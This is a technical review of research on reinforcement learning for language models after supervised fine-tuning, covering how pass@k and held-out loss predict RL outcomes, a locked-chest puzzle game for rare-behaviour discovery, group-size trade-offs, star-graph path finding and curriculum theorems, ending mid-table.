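Companies often have one team for SFT and another for reinforcement learning, and the first team passes on its highest-scoring checkpoint. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested this practice on models of up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU hours. In one set of runs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after reinforcement learning.

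Repeating examples and choosing short ones both raised the score after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) more than the score after reinforcement learning. A Mistral model kept improving during SFT for up to four passes over the same examples, but its score after reinforcement learning stopped improving at two. Some repetition did help, since two passes over half the examples usually beat one pass over all of them. Short examples are easy to learn because they resemble what the model already writes. Models trained on them scored well early but often finished lower after reinforcement learning than models trained on a mixture of lengths. For Qwen3-4B, several kinds of SFT raised the score at first but led to a worse final result than reinforcement learning on the base model.

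Suppose one model always solves 40 of 100 problems and never solves the other 60, while a second model solves each of the 100 problems 30% of the time. The first has the higher pass@1, at 40% against 30%, but each group of its attempts at a problem is all right or all wrong, so it learns nothing from GRPO. The second has a pass@64 of almost 100%, and many of its groups contain both right and wrong attempts.

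Real checkpoints show a milder version of this. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compares a moderately trained checkpoint with an overtrained one on MATH-500. Overtraining raised pass@1 from 15.2% to 15.8%, but accuracy over several attempts fell from 30.5% to 27.0%. The entropy of the model's next-token probabilities also fell, from 0.184 to 0.024. With so little variety, separate attempts tend to repeat the same mistake.

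Kang and colleagues therefore tried two other predictors. One was pass@64. The other was the model's loss on held-out worked solutions, which starts to rise when SFT overfits. They compared how well each predictor ranked the checkpoints by their final scores, where 1 means a perfect ranking:

| What differed between the checkpoints | Model | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
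| Number of examples and passes | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | 0.94 | – |
| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | 0.98 | – |

The last two rows have no figures for held-out loss because each checkpoint was trained on a different kind of example, so no single held-out set would be fair to all of them. The correlations are strong, but each comes from only 10 to 17 SFT checkpoints. The table also leaves out Qwen3, whose final scores were mostly too close together to rank, so it doesn't show how well the predictors work on the model that SFT harmed most clearly.

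Later work finds the same reversal in some models but not in others. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), the highest-scoring SFT checkpoint of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model was the worst starting point for GRPO with every seed. With a DeepSeek model, the checkpoints ranked in exactly the same order before and after reinforcement learning. A high score is therefore misleading when the model has gained it by losing variety, but it is not a bad sign in itself.

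*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes starting reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-parameter model after 1, 8 and 16 passes of SFT. The runs that started after 1 and 16 passes collapsed, although the model had a higher pass@1 after 16 passes than after 8. After 16 passes, the probabilities from the sampling software and the training software also differed about five times as much as they had after 8. That mismatch could cause a collapse even if the model still produced varied answers.

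### What base pass@k can predict

Bansal and colleagues found a similar relationship without SFT. Pre-training checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterwards, on both GSM8K and MATH. They suggest measuring pass@k beforehand as a test of whether a run will be worthwhile, since it takes little compute.

Later checkpoints are better at almost everything, so some of this correlation would appear even if reinforcement learning added the same amount to all of them. The test can't predict which seeds will fail, because runs with different seeds start from the same checkpoint and therefore the same pass@k. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some seeds produced a large gain and others almost none.

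Before SFT, too, single-attempt accuracy can be a poor predictor of how much reinforcement learning will help. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B on artificial arithmetic problems. Two checkpoints started at 3.5% accuracy, but with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best from the other 55%. These are the best of several seeds, so they exaggerate the typical difference, but a gap this large is hard to explain by luck.

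Their earliest checkpoints barely improved even with correct rewards, which seems to conflict with the gain that Bansal and colleagues saw after 4 billion tokens. The difference in training data probably explains this. Bansal and colleagues' model was trained on a curated mixture from the start, whereas OLMo 2 7B was first trained on almost 4 trillion tokens, mostly from the web, and got a curated mixture only in mid-training. The first 5 billion tokens of mid-training raised its accuracy on the arithmetic problems from 2.5% to 13.5%. The number of tokens a model has been trained on is therefore a poor guide to when reinforcement learning can begin.

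Mao and colleagues also tested whether the difference between checkpoints comes entirely from the attempts they produce. They took one checkpoint from the end of ordinary pre-training and one from just after mid-training began, and trained both on the same stored attempts with the same random rewards. On attempts generated by the earlier checkpoint, the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. On attempts generated by the later checkpoint, they gained 2.9 and 13.7 points, respectively. Because the rewards were random, the sizes of these gains may not carry over to ordinary training. But the later checkpoint gained much more from identical attempts and rewards, and measures based only on sampled answers, including pass@k, cannot fully capture that difference.

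## Counting the successes a run can expect: a puzzle game with locked chests

Pass@k describes a checkpoint, and Kang and colleagues could rank checkpoints with it quite well. But it doesn't account for how many problems the model will see during a run, or how many attempts it will make at each. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Ruben Sanchez-Corcuera and three colleagues at the University of Deusto combined all of this into one number, which predicts fairly well whether a run will learn a rare behaviour. They wrote a small text game, pre-trained models from scratch on scripted play, and carried out more than 1,500 reinforcement learning runs.

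### A key that usually works

The player stands in a room where one to three obstacles, such as a locked chest, block the exit. Two tools lie beside each obstacle, and one of them is the default. For example, the key opens the chest, and the torch melts the ice wall. Nine such rules are for testing, and thirty more fill out the games.

Normally the default tool, say a key, works 80% of the time, and the other tool, say a hammer, never works. Sometimes the lock has changed, and then the key never works and the hammer always does. The game shows the word "nothing" after every failure, so a player whose key has failed can't tell bad luck from a changed lock.

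Suppose a share $\nu$ of chests have changed. After $k$ failures of the key, the probability that this chest is one of them is

$$\pi(k)=\frac{\nu}{\nu+(1-\nu)\,0.2^k},$$

because a normal chest survives $k$ tries with probability $0.2^k$ and a changed one always does. With $\nu=5\%$, the probability is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. If the player has one try left, the hammer wins with probability $\pi$ and the key with probability $0.8(1-\pi)$. The hammer is therefore the better bet once $\pi$ exceeds $0.8/1.8\approx 0.44$. The best policy for such a chest is to try the key twice and then pick up the hammer.

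The scripted player in the pre-training games instead switched with a probability equal to its belief, so after two failures it chose the hammer 57% of the time, although choosing it every time would have won more often. Each training set held 9 million games, and a model with 10.7 million parameters trained on each game once.

To make the right switch rare, the group replaced most of these games with games by a second player, who kept using the key until it had failed four times. Across seven levels, the frequency of the switch in the training games ranged from 1 in 23 decisions after two failures to 1 in 23,000. The second player waited just as long to switch on the thirty filler rules, so the model couldn't learn to switch early from those.

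Reinforcement learning used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. A standard run took 200 steps of 512 attempts, or 102,400 attempts. Each problem had one obstacle, and an attempt earned a reward of 1 for leaving the room within a limit of four to seven moves. The pre-training games had allowed 20 moves, but with that limit every attempt would have won, leaving no differences in reward within a group for the model to learn from.

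### Hedged choices become decisions

The group first trained models that had seen only the player who switches in time. These are the average probabilities they gave to the hammer:

| How often the rule changes | Failures so far | Correct belief | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| 5% | 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% |
| 30% | 1 | 68% | 67% | 84% |

Before reinforcement learning, the models hedged almost exactly as the scripted player had. The parity models showed the same calibration, reproducing the share of long answers in their data. After reinforcement learning, the models in the puzzle game used the hammer less often where the key was the better bet and more often where the hammer was the better bet.

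Training did not make the models more likely to keep using the key after it failed, even though most winning attempts use the key. Those wins mostly come on the first try. After two failures, more than half of the chests still closed have changed, and only the hammer earns any reward on those. The trained models' choices no longer matched the correct belief, but the models won more often. Training closed between 74% and 95% of the gap in reward between the base model and the best possible play.

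### All nine rules or none

For the rarity experiment, the researchers trained ten base models at each of the seven levels, with groups of 4, 16 and 64 attempts, for a total of 210 runs. When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 decisions in the pre-training games, nine out of ten runs with small groups learned it. When it appeared in 1 in 232 or fewer, none of the 90 runs learned it, and training reduced the hammer's already small probability by between a quarter and a half.

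If no attempt on a changed chest uses the hammer, all the attempts fail and the group produces no update. Normal chests keep rewarding the key, and since the two kinds of chest look the same, the model comes to prefer the key on changed chests too. This is consistent with the earlier calculation for competing styles of answer, in which the more successful style always gains, because that calculation describes the average update. After two failures the average does favour the hammer, but only because it includes winning attempts that these runs rarely or never sampled.

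The group counted a rule as learned if the probability of switching after two or three failures rose by more than 5 percentage points, beyond measurement noise. A run took off if it learned more than half of the nine rules. Few runs were close to this threshold, since 138 learned no rule, 53 learned all nine, and only 19 fell in between. Many of the 138 come from the rarest levels, where failure was close to certain, but the runs that learned any rules also rarely stopped at a few.

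In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching to it on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. The model had evidently learned a general strategy of trying the other tool after the default fails. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest that all 39 rules share one mechanism inside the model, which is strengthened by a success on any of them, but they haven't looked inside the models to check.

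Near the boundary, whether a run took off depended a good deal on luck. The same base model might take off with one group size and not with another. Across the three group sizes, 21 of 30 runs took off at the most frequent level and 10 of 30 at the rarest level where any did. Someone who did only one run at that rarest level could have concluded either that the switch was learnable or that it wasn't.

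### The number of successful groups

Let $q$ be the probability that one attempt at a problem with a changed chest switches after two or three failures and then wins. The chance that a group of $N$ attempts contains at least one winning switch is then

$$1-(1-q)^N .$$

This is pass@k with $k$ equal to the group size, except that only wins with the new behaviour count. Adding it up over every group in the run gives the expected number of successful groups. If problem $i$ has probability $q_i$ and the run presents each problem $r$ times,

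$$D=\sum_i r\,\big(1-(1-q_i)^N\big).$$

Every $q_i$ comes from the base model before training starts. The group read the probability of the winning switch directly from the model at each decision and sampled only the rest of the attempt. Sampling everything would have been too slow, since at the rarest levels the model might choose the hammer once in 100,000 decisions.

A curve fitted to 400 runs relates this number to the chance of take-off:

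$$P=1-\exp\!\big(-e^{-5.75+3.47\log_{10}D}\big)\approx 1-\exp\!\big(-(D/45)^{1.5}\big).$$

The change has about a 10% chance of happening with 10 expected successful groups, 50% with 35, and 90% with 80. If every successful group had the same independent chance of setting off the change, the exponent in the simpler form would be 1. An exponent of 1.5 suggests that successes build on each other, perhaps because each one makes the next more likely.

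The formula also shows the effect of putting the same attempts into larger groups. Take a standard run of 102,400 attempts in which 5% of the problems reward the switch, and suppose $q=0.02$ on all of those problems. Groups of 4 make 25,600 groups, of which 1,280 are on problems that reward the switch. Each of these 1,280 has a $1-0.98^4=7.8\%$ chance of containing at least one winning switch, so we expect about 99 successful groups.

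| Group size | Groups facing a changed chest | Chance that one contains a winning switch | Successful groups expected | Predicted chance of take-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,280 | 7.8% | 99 | 96% |
| 16 | 320 | 28% | 88 | 93% |
| 64 | 80 | 73% | 58 | 76% |
| 256 | 20 | 99% | 20 | 25% |

The expected number of winning attempts is the same in every row, about 102. With groups of 256, each successful group contains roughly five winning attempts but adds only one to the count.

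The real runs followed this order. With the most frequent switch, nine of ten runs took off with groups of 4, nine with 16, three with 64 and one with 256. The number fell more steeply than in the example, probably because the chances of winning were less evenly spread. A limit of four or five moves leaves no time for two failed keys and a switch, so about half of the changed chests could never reward the switch.

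When $q$ is very small, group size hardly affects the expected number of successful groups, because $1-(1-q)^N$ is close to $Nq$ and the total depends almost entirely on the number of attempts. At $q=0.0001$, the expected number in the example run is about 0.5 for any of these group sizes.

It is less clear why extra winners in a group add so little. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues say that one winner already points the update towards the hammer. But in a group of 256 with five winners, each winner has an advantage of 251/256, so together they should push the update almost five times as hard as one winner would. The optimizer could be responsible, because AdamW, the usual choice, rescales its steps, which reduces the effect of a large gradient. But under plain gradient descent, which doesn't rescale steps, counting groups still predicted take-off better than counting attempts.

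### Repeated problems and larger budgets

Showing a run the same problems repeatedly can help it take off. With groups of 256 and a fixed set of 400 problems, one of ten runs took off when each problem appeared once, and all ten did when each appeared eight times. If only the number of different problems mattered, fewer than one of the ten would have been expected to take off. The extra training steps don't explain the difference either, because six of ten runs took off on 1,600 new problems whether or not those problems were spread over four times as many steps.

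Repetition helped more than the count predicted. Another test, with groups of 4, kept the number of groups fixed while using fewer problems, so each problem appeared more often. Six of ten runs took off when each problem appeared once, eight when it appeared 8 times, and all ten when it appeared 32 or 64 times. The count predicted about six in every case because it uses the base model's success rate, but the success rate rises during training. After 100 steps, the chance of a winning switch had grown about sixfold on problems the model had seen eight times.

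Repetition can cause memorization, which may have spoiled some of the early-checkpoint runs by Bansal and colleagues. Memorization doesn't seem to have been a problem here. On 2,000 separate test problems, the chance of a winning switch grew 2.5-fold in the runs with eight repeats and fell to 0.7 of its starting value in the runs without repeats.

The count also changes how to interpret the 90 failures. At a rate of 1 in 232, the standard budget gave too few successful groups for take-off to be likely. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues repeated those runs with four and eight times as many attempts, and 15 of 20 took off, against 15.1 predicted. The 400 runs behind the curve appear to include these 20, which makes the agreement a little less impressive. Still, a switch that had looked impossible to discover turned out to need more attempts. If the switch were ten times rarer, then by the formula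 a run would need about 40 times the standard budget for an even chance of take-off.

Although much depends on luck, one long run worked better than several fresh starts with the same total compute. A single run at eight times the standard budget took off in nine cases out of ten. When the group split the same number of attempts into two, four or eight restarts from the base model, at least one restart took off in seven, five and three cases out of ten, respectively. Each restart loses whatever progress the previous one had made towards more frequent successes. Continuing a failed run worked in 21 of 30 cases, a rate the group could not distinguish from that of starting afresh with a similar budget.

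### A threshold that depends on the recipe

The figure of 35 applies to one game and one training recipe. The researchers changed the recipe in twelve ways and repeated seven of the tests each time, for a total of 910 runs, including those with the original recipe. Lower learning rates or plain gradient descent required two to three times as many successful groups. A strong KL penalty, or dividing the advantage by the standard deviation, required about 50% more. Model size, from 1.3 million to 85 million parameters, made no detectable difference.

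In every setting, the number of successful groups predicted take-off better than the number of winning attempts or of distinct problems. But when the researchers predicted one setting's threshold from the others, the prediction failed for lower learning rates and new model sizes. So a developer with a different model can compute the count beforehand, but would still need trial runs to learn how large it must be.

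They also tried the game on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with ordinary pre-training. It won only 60% of normal games, and nearly all its losses came from replies that were not valid moves. They therefore could not train it on the game, so the count of expected successes remains untested on a model of that size.

### The case for larger groups

Other researchers recommend larger groups, and one reason is the risk that training suppresses rare solutions. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, consider a problem that a model can solve in a common way and a rare way. If an attempt succeeds with total probability $\mu$, and in the rare way with probability $\tau$, the chance that a group produces an update without containing the rare solution is

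$$(1-\tau)^N-(\mu-\tau)^N-(1-\mu)^N .$$

The first term is the chance that the rare solution is missing. The other two subtract the chances that every attempt succeeds in the common way or that every attempt fails. With a common solution at 50% and a rare one at 2%, 48% of groups of 2 produce an update without containing the rare solution, as do 84% of groups of 8, 52% of groups of 32 and 8% of groups of 128. Such an update tends to strengthen the common solution at the rare one's expense. Medium-sized groups are the riskiest, because very small ones often produce no update and very large ones usually contain the rare solution. *BroRL* (2025) recommends very large groups for similar reasons.

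Evidence from larger models supports both sides. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to compare group sizes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. For a fixed number of attempts, the best group size grew with the budget and then levelled off. On problems that the base model solved at most once in 16 attempts, it levelled off sooner, and groups of 512 finished with lower accuracy than smaller ones. They explain that large groups use many attempts on problems that give no signal, while small groups leave time for more updates on problems that do. Larger groups did leave fewer problems completely unsolved.

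These results are consistent with the chest game if a run's needs change as it progresses. At first it needs enough successful groups to get started, and small groups produce more of these on a tight budget. Once successes are plentiful, less noisy updates and better coverage of rare solutions matter more, and larger groups help with both. No experiment here tests this explanation directly.

### When one success doesn't help with the next problem

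In the chest game, a success on one rule helps with all the others. Ordinary mathematics and physics problems have less in common, so the total number of successes may be a poor guide to any particular problem.

Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, trained small Qwen and Llama models on mathematics and tracked the problems each model initially solved less than 10% of the time. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, 26% of these problems improved steadily. Another 30% stayed below 10% even though the model had sampled correct answers to them during training. The researchers then included one correct attempt in eight in every update on a problem, reusing old successes where necessary. The gap between the two sets of problems remained, and using groups of 64 attempts didn't close it either.

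They found that the updates from correct answers to these problems pointed in different directions from the updates on other problems, so progress on the others didn't carry over. Many of the correct answers also followed incoherent or wrong reasoning. Such an answer would not count as a success in the chest game, where an attempt has to win by using the hammer. Applying the count to mathematics would mean recognising which correct answers came from the skill to be learned, which is much harder than checking a final number.

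Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, reports a similar lack of transfer in a small run on physics problems with an 8-billion-parameter model. The model's solve rate on a problem rose only after it had sampled a success on that problem. Noukhovitch (2026), in *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, tracked how Olmo 3 7B did on 30 held-out competition questions while it trained on other mathematics. The model improved a great deal on the questions it had sometimes solved at the start, but most of those it had failed in all 32 initial attempts stayed unsolved.

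## A path-finding task with no reward, and the effect of easier problems

On some tasks, training on easier problems helps a model learn harder ones that it has never solved. Prakash and Buvanesh studied one such task. They chose it because a program can generate problems at any difficulty and solving them requires no knowledge of the world.

### Ten branches and no reward

The task is to find a path through a star graph, in which several separate branches lead out from a centre node. The model receives a shuffled list of edges (the connections between nodes), each written as a pair of node numbers. It also receives the numbers of the centre and of the node at the end of one branch, and must write out the path between them. For example, if the edges are 81–252, 97–124, 285–182, 97–285, 97–81 and 124–199, the path from the centre, 97, to 252 is 97, 81, 252. This is a three-by-three graph,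 with three branches of three nodes each, counting the centre.

The only choice is which branch to take from the centre, since every later node leads to just one new node. Tracing the path backwards from the destination involves no choice. A model that works forwards has to follow one branch after another until it finds the one that ends at the destination.

The base model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model already tuned to follow instructions. Before reinforcement learning, it solved about 20% of three-by-three graphs. Picking a branch at random and following it without error would solve 33%, so the model must often have made mistakes along the way. Prakash and Buvanesh trained the model with Dr. GRPO, using five attempts per problem and an outcome reward. The training worked on three-by-three and five-by-five graphs.

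On ten-by-ten graphs, which have 90 edges, the model earned no reward during training and solved no test graphs afterwards. Picking a branch at random and following it correctly would have succeeded one time in ten. At that rate, 41% of groups of five attempts would have contained a success, so choosing the branch can't have been the model's only difficulty.

### Step rewards that depend on a later success

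Three other methods seemed better suited to this problem. VinePPO gives separate credit to each step of an attempt. It estimates the value $V$ of an unfinished text by having the model complete it several times and averaging the rewards. The advantage of a step is the change in value that it brings:

$$A(\text{step}) = V(\text{text after the step}) - V(\text{text before the step}).$$

If one of three completions sampled from before a step succeeds, and two of three sampled from after it succeed, the step has an advantage of $2/3-1/3=1/3$. If no completion succeeds, every value is zero, and so is every advantage. VinePPO therefore gave the model nothing to learn from on ten-by-ten graphs, even when Prakash and Buvanesh increased the number of completions.

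The next method, Progress Rewards, uses the same subtraction but has a different model, called the prover, complete the text. The method adds the resulting step advantages to the ordinary ones. When the prover was based on the untrained model, all its completions failed, so the step advantages were again zero.

Prakash and Buvanesh then tried two provers that could do the task. One, which they had trained on five-by-five graphs, solved about 65% of ten-by-ten graphs. The other, which they had trained on a mixture of five-by-five and ten-by-ten graphs, solved about 85%. About 50% of the step advantages were now nonzero with the first prover and about 60% with the second, but the model still solved no test graphs. Its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words.

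They suspect that the provers were too different from the model in training. A step can be useful to a prover that can search a graph without being useful to a model that can't. The provers may also have been too strong. Each had four tries per completion, so even the weaker one would solve about 98% of the graphs from the start if its tries were independent. A good step could then hardly raise the value.

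The fourth method, best-of-N fine-tuning, trains the model to get at least one of $N$ attempts right, in the hope of producing more varied answers. If $p$ is the chance that a single attempt fails, the method weights right and wrong attempts by

$$g^+(p)=\frac{N p^{N-1}}{1-p^N},\qquad g^-(p)=\frac{N(1-p^{N-1})}{1-p^N}.$$

The weight on a right attempt grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1, so a rare success would have a large influence on training, but the model had no successes here. These runs used $N=8$, which puts the weight on a wrong attempt between 7 and 8 at any failure rate, so training mostly pushed the model hard away from whatever it had just written. Even with the weights clipped to 3, the answers degenerated into repeated characters. A stronger KL penalty early in training prevented this, but the model still earned no reward.

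Prakash and Buvanesh had to write their own versions of several methods. All four worked on three-by-three graphs, which makes a simple programming error unlikely. But best-of-N fine-tuning also failed on five-by-five graphs, where plain Dr. GRPO succeeded, so the lack of reward may not be the only reason it failed. The experiments didn't test partial credit that does not depend on full success, such as a reward for each correct edge.

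### Five-by-five graphs made the difference

Prakash and Buvanesh then returned to plain Dr. GRPO and changed only the data. When half the training problems were five-by-five graphs and half were ten-by-ten, the model learned to solve both. They trained the stronger of the two provers this way, and it solved about 85% of ten-by-ten graphs. The weaker prover solved about 65% of them without having trained on any, which is even better evidence of transfer.

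A rough calculation shows how success on small graphs can make large ones solvable. Suppose the model follows one branch after another until it finds the destination, and gets each edge right with probability $s$. If there are $d$ branches of $m$ edges and the destination is equally likely to be on any of them, the chance of success is

$$\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}s^{mk}.$$

The model's 20% success rate on three-by-three graphs corresponds to $s\approx0.62$. With that $s$, it would solve 3.5% of five-by-five graphs but only 0.14% of ten-by-ten ones. If training on five-by-five graphs raises $s$ to 0.99, it would solve 89% of five-by-five graphs and 63% of ten-by-ten ones. The real starting rate on ten-by-ten graphs was probably below 0.14%, since finding the next edge in a list of 90 is harder than in a list of six.

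Prakash and Buvanesh similarly suggest that the easier graphs teach reusable skills, such as following a branch to its end and going back to try another. Reinforcement learning can then search over combinations of these skills, which are far fewer than the possible sequences of tokens.

Two other kinds of easy graph did not help. In both cases the average training reward levelled off at about 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the problems and none of the hard half.

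- With graphs of two branches and five nodes per branch, the model often learned to check just two branches before answering. That should still find the destination in a fifth of ten-by-ten graphs, so it probably also made mistakes on the longer branches.
- With graphs of five branches and two nodes per branch, the destination is next to the centre. The correct answer is simply the two nodes named in the question, and the model showed no sign of backtracking on harder graphs.

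An easy problem therefore helps only if it rewards the behaviour that the hard problem needs. On a new task, it may be hard to tell in advance which problems do this. Prakash and Buvanesh recommend training on problems of every available difficulty. When they trained on equal shares of all four kinds of graph, the average training reward reached 1.0 and the model learned to solve ten-by-ten graphs.

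This shows that the two unhelpful kinds did no harm, but not that variety alone is enough, because the mixture included five-by-five graphs, which had already worked by themselves. A mixture of the two unhelpful kinds with ten-by-ten graphs would have been a better test.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) add in a blog post that supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions also helped, though it ties later training to the style of those solutions. They tested one base model on one type of task. After a run whose reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps, *What Broke & Why* similarly recommends using an easier task, increasing the difficulty gradually, and checking before training that some groups contain both successes and failures.

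### No successes in 800 attempts

This kind of check can make a task look more hopeless than it is. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) trained a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on star graphs with 25 branches of 20 nodes. Before training, the model failed all 800 attempts, 16 at each of 50 graphs. Choosing a branch at random and following it correctly would succeed 4% of the time, or in about 32 of those attempts.

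Ordinary reinforcement learning did eventually work without easier graphs in the mixture. Reward stayed near zero for about 250 steps, or 64,000 attempts, and then rose. Eight hundred failures are consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.4%, and even a much lower rate would produce some successes in 64,000 attempts. This fits the finding from the chest game that a behaviour can look impossible to learn when the run is just too short.

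Tiwari and colleagues also found a way to make reward rise sooner. Every six training steps, another language model read some of the failed attempts, with feedback on where each path went wrong, and rewrote the instructions in the prompt. The model being trained then earned measurable reward by about step 50. Rewriting the prompts took up to about 8,000 extra attempts by that point, but the total number of attempts was still only about a third of what ordinary training used before its reward rose. With the early prompts, the model solved only a few graphs, which was enough for reinforcement learning to build on.

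### Following one of two chains

Ran-Milo and colleagues proved when easier problems determine whether a model learns a task related to the star graph. The input lists the one-way edges of two separate chains of $n$ nodes each and gives a starting node on one of them. The model writes one node after another until it reaches the end of either chain, and earns a reward of 1 if that chain contains the starting node. A problem is simple if the starting node is close to the end of its chain.

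Unlike parity, this task probably requires intermediate steps. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory holds, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer in one step for chains of every length, but one layer is enough if the model writes out the nodes along the way.

An outcome reward does not require the model to take the direct route, because a model that wanders back and forth along the right chain will eventually reach the right end and get the same reward. The theorems therefore address both whether the model learns the task at all and whether it learns the efficient method.

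Both theorems concern a one-layer linear transformer that starts with a weak preference for stepping forward. If $p_{\text{fwd}}$, $p_{\text{bwd}}$ and $p_{\text{switch}}$ are the probabilities that its first step goes forward, goes backward or crosses to the other chain, the assumption is that

$$p_{\text{fwd}}>p_{\text{bwd}}+\zeta\qquad\text{and}\qquad p_{\text{switch}}>\upsilon$$

for some positive constants $\zeta$ and $\upsilon$. The first condition represents a little competence from pre-training. The second makes sure that the model doesn't start out close to a solution. Training adjusts only the model's attention, the part that determines which edges it uses to choose the next node. It also follows the exact average gradient over all problems and attempts, so there is no luck in what the model happens to sample.

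In the first theorem, a share $c$ of the training problems start within $s$ steps of the end, where $s$ stays fixed as the chains get longer. The rest start at least some fixed fraction of the chain's length away. After a training time of

$$t=O\!\left(\frac{n^2}{c\,\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

every step the model takes goes forward with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, wherever on the chain it starts. If the chains are twice as long, the bound is four times as large, and if simple problems are half as common, it doubles. To walk a whole chain without error, the model needs $\varepsilon$ to be about $1/n$ or smaller, which makes the bound grow as $n^4$. That is still polynomial. The theorem excludes problems of intermediate difficulty, but Ran-Milo and colleagues think this is a side effect of their proof, because including such problems caused no trouble in their experiments.

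The second theorem covers training without simple problems, where every start is at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end. If $\pi_t$ is the distribution of the model's outputs after training time $t$, then there is a constant $\kappa>0$ such that

$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi_t,\pi_0)<\varepsilon\qquad\text{for all } t<\varepsilon^2e^{\kappa n}.$$

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest change in the probability of any set of outputs. Training therefore does not measurably change the model's outputs for a time that grows exponentially with the length of the chains.

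The reason differs from the one in the star-graph experiments. A model that wanders at random still reaches the right end about half the time, so it is often rewarded, but the reward gives almost no information about which steps were good. After jumping to a distant node, the model is equally likely to finish at either end. If $h$ is the chance of at least one such jump and $S$ is the success rate without one, the overall success rate is $(1-h)S+h/2$.

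Suppose that each step goes forward with probability 90% and otherwise jumps far away. Starting three steps from the end, the model succeeds about 86.5% of the time, and raising the probability of a forward step to 91% increases this to 87.7%. Starting 100 steps away, it succeeds almost exactly half the time, and the same improvement adds less than 0.003 percentage points. On simple problems, a slightly better step earns more reward, and the improvement then carries over to long chains.

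*Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) proves a related result for tree-shaped reasoning problems. Training on them in order of increasing depth reduces the number of samples required from exponential to polynomial.

Ran-Milo and colleagues also tested the chain task without most of their simplifying assumptions, using REINFORCE on sampled attempts and a small random starting state. With chains of 12 nodes, they trained one model only on problems that started at most four steps from the end. It solved every test problem, including those that needed 11 steps, by going directly forward. A model trained on all starting positions got 99.3% right and took the direct route 94.2% of the time.

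### Equations whose answer is 0 or 1

They then tried ordinary pre-trained models on harder problems. Each problem was a shuffled list of equations with 15 variables, all either 0 or 1, and asked for the value of one of them. Each variable depended on up to two others, and the difficulty was the length of the longest chain of dependencies leading to the answer. Training used GRPO with eight attempts per problem for 800 steps. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 test problems with chains of 14 links:

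| Chain lengths in training | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 14 only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| 1 to 14 | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| 1 to 9 | 91.6% | 98.6% |

Guessing is right half the time, so 52.9% is hardly better than chance. The models did far better after training on chains of up to nine links, all shorter than those in the test, than after training only on problems of the test's difficulty.

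On the hard problems, nearly every group of attempts produced an update, but the updates mostly reinforced lucky guesses. When every attempt is a guess with a 50% chance of success, more than 99% of groups of eight contain both right and wrong answers, so a shortage of mixed groups can't explain the failure.

Mixed problems are also more varied, and the variety alone might have helped. To test this, the group trained Qwen on two sets with three levels of difficulty each, keeping the share of the hardest problems the same. Accuracy was 96.8% when the levels ranged from easy to hard and 52.9% when all three were close to the hardest. Training only on very easy problems also failed to prepare the model for the hardest ones. On the simple chain task, problems of up to four steps had been enough, so how hard the training problems must be depends on the task.

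Easier problems also helped a model that had seen worked solutions in pre-training, though the contrast was smaller. Ran-Milo and colleagues used the 100-million-parameter model that Zhang, Neubig and Yue had pre-trained on artificial word problems with up to 10 operations. They tested it on 20-operation problems, allowing 128 attempts at each. The model solved 43% of the problems after reinforcement learning on 20-operation problems alone, and 85% after reinforcement learning on problems with 10 to 20 operations. These scores depend only on the final answer, so some successes may be lucky.

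The efficient method also prevailed in the equation task. Another language model examined 100 of the trained Qwen model's correct solutions to a version where the relevant variables formed a single chain. It judged that in 98 of them the Qwen model had traced the chain back from the question to a known value and then calculated forwards.

### When the steps in difficulty are too large

The two theorems about chains establish that simple problems matter, but not how to space the levels between simple and hard. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies this spacing. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and a curriculum is an order of training from easy to hard. The curriculum here is implicit because the trainer mixes all the difficulties from the start, and the model learns them in an order the trainer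 didn't set.

Their model is given a starting state and a list of $L$ operations to apply in order, and has to find the final state out of $d$ possible ones. It already knows how to apply any single operation. Through its attention, it has to learn which operation comes next. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the probability it gives to the correct next state and the probability it gives to an unrelated one. Once the model has begun to favour the right operation clearly enough, its success rate and the strength of the gradient are approximately

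$$J_L\approx\frac1d+\left(1-\frac1d\right)\Delta^L,\qquad \text{gradient}\;\propto\;\Delta^L(1-\Delta).$$

The gradient is small when $\Delta$ is low, because the model almost never completes a long problem correctly. It is small again when $\Delta$ is close to 1, because there is little left to improve. These are the values of $\Delta^L(1-\Delta)$ for three problem lengths:

| $\Delta$ | 5 operations | 15 operations | 45 operations |
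|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.000015 | 0.00000000000001 |
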